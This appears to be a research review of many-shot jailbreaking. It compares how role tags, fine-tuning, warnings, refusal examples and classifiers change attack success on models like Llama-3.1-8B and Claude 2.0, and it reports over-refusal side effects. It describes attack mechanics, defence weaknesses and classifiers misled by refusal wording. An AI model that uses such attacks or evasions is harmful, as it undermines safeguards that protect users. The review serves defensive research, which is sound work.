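In the earlier study, Anil and colleagues found that changing the role tags for the insult questions shifted the starting point of the power law but hardly affected its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery also found no change in slope on this task, the only one the two studies share. Llama's slope was −0.013 with both the standard tags and improvised labels. Their text describes flattening on all four datasets, but their figures show it only for the harmful requests.

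Changing the speaker tags made the attack slightly more effective on Claude 2.0 but clearly less effective on Llama-3.1-8B. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the Llama model is too weak to work out what unfamiliar tags mean, in which case stripping tags would protect larger models less. Claude 2.0 could tell from context, within a few exchanges, which speaker was the assistant.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the insult results. Llama still insulted the user in more than half of its replies, but it should have stopped copying the insults if it couldn't tell which speaker was the assistant. Improvised labels may instead weaken the demonstrations' influence without removing it, leaving enough to change the tone of an answer but not enough to overcome a refusal.

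### Meta's own defence

Llama-3.1-8B had probably received some training against the attack before any of these experiments. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes fine-tuning its models on examples in which a safe response follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. According to Meta, this effectively neutralized attacks with up to 256 demonstrations, with little or no increase in mistaken refusals.

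Most later results for the 8B model look much worse. Before fine-tuning the model, Ackerman and Panickssery found that it gave inappropriate answers to 21–46% of harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 74.8% on AdvBench. However, the model gave no harmful answers in Kim and colleagues' tests with a neutral instruction, which supports Meta.

Meta's published comparison covers only its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and uses internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Meta also found that its 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model to be similarly safe, so the same training may have protected the 8B model less.

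Meta's test may also have been easier for the model to pass. Its final request was unrelated to the preceding dialogues, while Ackerman and Panickssery drew the target and the demonstrations from the same dataset. A topic mismatch often weakens the attack. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and Patel kept their target requests separate from their demonstrations and still found that harmful demonstrations raised the 8B model's compliance.

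Meta also did not fully test its claim about mistaken refusals. Its many-shot test contained no harmless requests, so it could not show whether the trained model wrongly refuses an innocent question after a series of harmful dialogues.

Training against multi-turn attacks in general gives partial protection against many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods, MTSA and MUSE, on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack's success rate on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. But MUSE also raised mistaken refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 9% to 28%. Some of MUSE's protection may come from refusing more often overall, which was not the case for Ackerman and Panickssery's model.

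### Restored refusal or a learned pattern

If the attack leaves harm recognition intact, it is easy to explain why a small amount of training works. The model would already register that the target request is harmful, and the training would only have to reconnect this signal to refusal. Alternatively, the model may have learned to detect the attack from its form, such as a long series of dialogues with a compliant assistant, and to stop following the pattern. That would work whether or not the model still recognized the harm.

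The fine-tuned model refused almost every new request in Harmful2 and Harmful3. This fits the first explanation, since 4,000 examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are dangerous. But the attacks on these datasets had the same overall form as those in training, so a model that had only learned to recognize that form would also have refused.

The wording of the refusals is more informative. In the examples Ackerman and Panickssery print, the fine-tuned model's refusals include a reason specific to the request, such as theft or evading airport security, even after a long attack. So the model still had the information needed to judge the request when it wrote its reply. This doesn't show that the original model recognized the harm under attack, because the training may have restored recognition along with refusal. The fine-tuned model could also have begun to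 refuse because of the attack's pattern and only then produced a suitable reason.

The drop in mistaken refusals is also evidence that the training didn't simply teach the model to refuse more often. A closer link between harm recognition and refusal would let the model refuse harmful requests while answering those that only sound harmful. However, the OR-Bench requests came without demonstrations, so they test how the model treats ordinary prompts, not how it behaves under attack.

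HARC's training relies on the harm signal, and it helped least against an attack that left little of that signal. But Ackerman and Panickssery's training worked well against many-shot prompts, so either the signal survived those prompts or the training didn't rely on it.

Results on insults support a different explanation. The questions in that dataset are innocent and give the model no reason to refuse, yet the training nearly eliminated the insults. The training data included attacks with insults, so this was not transfer, but it does show that the same training can stop a model from copying bad behaviour without restoring any link between a harmful request and a refusal.

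The positive slopes support the same conclusion. If training had only reconnected recognition to refusal, extra demonstrations should have made little difference, and the slope should have been close to zero. On Harmful2 it was +0.010, so the prepared harmful reply became less likely as the attack got longer. The demonstrations had apparently become a cue to depart from the pattern, and longer attacks made that cue stronger.

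Dai and Patel's results for GPT-OSS-20B are weaker evidence. Harmless demonstrations slightly increased this model's compliance, and Dai and Patel suggest this might be because OpenAI's training against the attack left out mixtures of harmful and harmless demonstrations. Protection that depends on the make-up of the prompt would be consistent with a learned pattern, but their account of the training is a guess.

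A model can learn the attack's pattern without learning to refuse whenever it appears. The fine-tuned Llama refused after harmful dialogues but answered politely after insulting ones, so its reply still depended on the target request. It may have learned not to base its behaviour on that of an invented assistant, which fits the idea that the attack works by getting the model to adopt a role. The model could then judge the request much as it would without the dialogues, and the training would not need to repair its harm recognition.

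Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model only on attacks with harmful requests and then test it on attacks that elicit insults. If those attacks also failed, the model would have learned to resist the demonstrated pattern. Researchers could also put a harmless request after 48 harmful dialogues. The response would help show whether the model judges the request itself or has learned to refuse whatever follows such dialogues.

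Neither test would show whether the harm signal was present before the training. To find out, researchers would have to compare the original and fine-tuned models at the last instruction token under the same attack. If the harm signal were similar in both models but the refusal signal were strong only in the fine-tuned one, that would indicate that the attack had left harm recognition intact and the training had restored refusal.

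## What warnings and added refusals change

A company that runs a model can defend it without retraining by changing the text the model reads, for example by adding a warning or an example of an assistant refusing. Some additions of only a sentence or two stop attacks that fill tens of thousands of tokens. Such a short reminder gives the model no information about the target request, so its success suggests that the model already recognized the harm. *SDGO* (2025), a paper on safety training, takes this view and describes reminders and refusal examples as ways of using a model's own ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a reminder could also work by prompting a new judgement, changing the role the model plays, or being the last thing the model reads.

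### Refusals and warnings on Claude 2.0

Wei and colleagues proposed putting examples of the model refusing harmful requests before every user's prompt. The developer collects the requests and records how the model refuses them when nobody is attacking it. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with 20 refusals, followed by attacks of 8 to 205 demonstrations. At 205 demonstrations, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have worked better, but the researchers considered it impractical to keep adding them as attacks get longer.

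Written warnings were much more effective. Before the prompt, the researchers added a paragraph that cautioned the model about trick questions, asked it to weigh the intent behind the question and allowed it to refuse. After the target request, they added a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. The success rate fell to 2% at 205 demonstrations and stayed low for shorter attacks.

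According to the paper's main text, the test requests were all about deception, but the appendix describes 256 requests from every harm category. The appendix is probably right, because the attack success rate without a defense was 61%, which is closer to the main experiment's average of 59% across four categories than to its 73% for deception alone.

Anil and colleagues always used the two warnings together, so their result doesn't show which one was responsible. The reminder at the end is more likely. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, a safety reminder in the system prompt, which comes before the demonstrations, helped against short attacks but not long ones. With 128 demonstrations, the attack success rate was 42% without the reminder and 44% with it.

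### One refusal after the target request

Chen and colleagues added a single refusal example after the target request. The example, a one-line question about getting round security checks and a two-sentence refusal, was the same for every model and attack. They also tried it in other positions on Llama-3.1-8B, against attacks with 32 demonstrations. The last column below gives the change in the log-odds of the HarmBench success rate, relative to the undefended model.

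| Position of the refusal example | Success on HarmBench | Success on AdvBench | Change in log-odds (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% | – |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% | −0.9 |
| After the target request | 4.2% | 4.5% | −3.7 |

Ten refusal examples in front of the prompt left the HarmBench success rate at 55.0%, so one example at the end was far more effective. With that one example at the end, the success rate never exceeded 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with up to 256 demonstrations. The gain was smaller on models that already resisted the attack, such as GPT-4o, where the rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5%.

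The same example reduced Crescendo's success rate to zero on all four models in the main test, including GPT-4o, which had complied with every AdvBench request. Such uniform results may mean that the models were not replying to the target request. A different question and a refusal of that question come after it, so the model's reply may continue this refusal or discuss security checks. Llama Guard 3 judged only whether the reply was unsafe, so a harmless reply to the wrong question would count as a success for the defence.

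Results on ordinary tasks count against this explanation. With the refusal example in place, Llama-3.1-8B solved 77.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 78.1% without it. So on harmless prompts, the model goes back to the original question and answers it. It might behave differently after learning from dozens of harmful dialogues to follow the latest assistant turn.

### Why counting examples is not enough

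Adding 20 refusals to an attack with 205 demonstrations lowered its success rate on Claude 2.0 by seven points. That drop is small, but larger than expected if each refusal cancelled one demonstration, leaving the equivalent of 185. In the main experiment, the average success rate was 46% with 128 demonstrations and 59% with 205, so an attack with 185 should succeed about 56% of the time, a drop of three points.

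The same rule fails completely for the refusal after the target request. Under that rule, one refusal reduces 32 demonstrations to 31 and 256 to 255, so neither attack should become noticeably weaker.

The belief account can explain why one refusal outweighs many demonstrations, because it gives some evidence more weight than other evidence. It can explain why the refusal's position matters only if the character can change. In log-odds, the refusal example had about 16 times as much effect after the target request as at the start of the prompt. This figure is rough because it treats an average over many requests as a single probability, but no reasonable correction would make the two effects equal.

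Chen and colleagues attribute the strength of the refusal example to an asymmetry in safety training. Developers teach a model to respond to many kinds of harmful request with one narrow kind of refusal. A refusal example should therefore pull the model strongly in a single direction, while harmful demonstrations pull it weakly in scattered ones. This could explain why one example can outweigh many, but not why the same example does so little at the start. They also report no hidden states recorded with the defence in place, so the proposed pull towards refusal is untested.

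Recency is the obvious missing factor, and Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations also work best when they come last. But position does not matter in every long prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that, for GPT-OSS-120B with 16,000 tokens, placing the fragments of a harmful objective at the start, middle or end of a long text made little difference to how safely the model responded. The model had to combine those fragments as information, whereas demonstrations and refusals show it behaviour to imitate, so recency may matter mainly for imitation.

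A refusal example placed after the target request is recent, but it also separates the request from the reply. Researchers could test the effect of recency alone by putting the refusal immediately before the target request. If the attack still failed, recency would be enough to explain the defence's success. If the attack succeeded about as often as it does without the refusal, the defence would depend on separating the request from the reply.

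### Side effects

The added refusal seems to have only small side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, mistaken refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, a set of everyday questions that a cautious model might decline. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-document reading fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the added refusal increased response time by about 0.05 seconds.

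Anil and colleagues did not measure the side effects of their warnings. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, compared similar defences on three small models against seven jailbreaks, none of them the many-shot attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal examples lowered the average jailbreak success rate from 57% to 11%, and a safety reminder lowered it to 25%. But the refusal examples also made ordinary answers worse, lowering their average rating for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity from 4.56 to 3.76 out of 5. With the reminder, the rating was 4.50. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither defence lowered the rating by more than 0.13, and both defences gave less protection than on Llama.

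### Refusing more or telling requests apart

A reminder may help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only make the model readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects in 13 models with signal detection theory. They took the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, H, and the share of safe requests that it refused, FA, and calculated

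d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is about 2.05. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

System prompts mainly changed c. It averaged 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusing, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also lowered c, without a detectable change in d′. The three most advanced models answered only about 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from open-weight models.

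Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the hidden states of eight chat models. They wrote pairs of harmful and harmless questions around the same verb, such as "construct", and compared the hidden states with and without a safety prompt. The models already separated the two kinds of question without the prompt. Adding it moved both kinds towards refusal without noticeably widening the gap between them. Llama 2's official safety prompt raised that model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

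In ordinary use, a safety prompt seems to rely on a distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests. This is the best general support for inferring from the effect of reminders that the model still recognizes harm. However, neither study included harmful demonstrations, which might weaken that distinction before the reminder can take effect.

The figures for many-shot attacks cover only harmful requests, so they are not enough to determine whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. With warnings, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests. Suppose it refused the other 98%. If it also refused 98% of harmless requests after the same demonstrations, d′ would be zero, and the warnings would have made it refuse nearly everything indiscriminately. If it refused only 5% of harmless requests, d′ would be about 3.7, and the model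 would clearly still tell the two apart. Anil and colleagues report no such test. Chen and colleagues did test harmless requests, but apparently without placing harmful demonstrations before them.

### Recognition before or after the reminder

Even a high d′ would not show when the model recognized the harm. Similarly, a speeding driver who slows down when a passenger mentions the limit may have known the speed all along, or may have looked at the speedometer only after the remark.

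Ding and colleagues found that models can recognize that a jailbreak prompt is harmful and still comply with it. When asked, Llama-3.1-8B identified all the prompts from an attack called DeepInception as harmful, but it resisted only 34% of them when it simply had to reply. Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of the prompts from another attack, ReNeLLM, and resisted 8%. The models could therefore recognize the harm, but may have done so only when asked.

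Ding and colleagues used PCA to plot the final-token hidden states of all their prompts, including jailbreaks, and fitted a boundary between the plain harmful prompts and the benign ones. Jailbreak prompts lay closer to the benign side, and adding an instruction to judge them moved them back towards the harmful side. The instruction may have produced a judgement that had been missing, or it may have restored only the refusal signal. This kind of boundary cannot separate harm from refusal, and the same limitation applies to the many-shot drift.

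Having the models judge harm was also not enough on its own to change their behaviour. Ding and colleagues' full defence tells the model to check the request for harm and how to respond to the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, two of the hardest attacks still succeeded 58% of the time with only the first instruction and 28% with only the second, but almost never with both. The measure counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so it overstates how many answers were harmful. Anil and colleagues' warnings also combine the two instructions, telling the model to weigh the intent and to reply only if its principles allow. The warnings are therefore poor evidence that models recognise harm without being prompted.

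The refusal example from Chen and colleagues is better evidence in this respect because it does not ask for a judgement. It also comes after the target request, so it does not change the hidden states at the request. If later tokens drew on a harm signal already present in those states, the model had recognized the harm before it reached the example. But later tokens can also attend to the request's words, so the model could recognize the harm only at that point. Measuring the harm signal at the end of the request would distinguish these two possibilities, and the result would be the same with or without the example.

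### A change of role

Anil and colleagues' warnings refer to the model's "core values" and principles, which the invented assistant in the demonstrations lacks, so the warnings may return the model to its usual role. A refusal in an assistant turn could do the same by showing the assistant declining a request.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined safety examples with either a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, or a task prompt, which describes its task as giving safe answers. Adding examples raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 with the task prompt. They conclude that the examples reinforce the role but draw attention away from the task. The 2.0-point gain is small, and the attacks were short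 ones such as DAN, so the results make a role-based explanation only somewhat more plausible.

Removing the speaker tags had a similar effect. In tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, it stopped nearly all harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B without adding a warning, refusal or request for a judgement. Refusal can evidently return when the invented assistant becomes less convincing. If warnings work in the same way, they show that the model can still judge harm in its normal role, but not whether it recognises harm while playing the invented assistant.

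### Separate classifiers

A developer can also use a separate model to read prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. *Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with Few Examples* describes a prompt classifier fine-tuned on automatically generated variants of observed attacks. The classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less familiar ones by a factor of more than 15.

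Many-shot prompts should be easy to detect in this way because they contain so much openly harmful text. Chen and colleagues used only demonstrations in which Llama Guard 3 rated both the question and the answer as unsafe, so a filter based on that classifier could have flagged every attack at the first demonstration. Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to most of the target requests.

The classifier's success shows that the harm is detectable in the text, but not that the attacked model detects it. The classifier has its own weights and a single task, and it can classify each question and answer separately, without a hundred compliant dialogues before it. A detector such as Latent Guard provides more relevant evidence because it uses the attacked model's own hidden states.

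Classifiers that read answers can mistake refusal wording for proof of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), such wording caused all seven classifiers tested to change some verdicts from harmful to harmless. Their training data may explain this, because a classifier can learn this error if it rarely sees a harmful response that contains a refusal. Among responses to harmful prompts, one common dataset had no such responses, and another had only 114, or 0.58% of its refusals. If Llama Guard 3 has the same weakness, it may have missed replies that began with a refusal and then gave harmful help, in which case the 4.2% success rate against the added refusal is too low.
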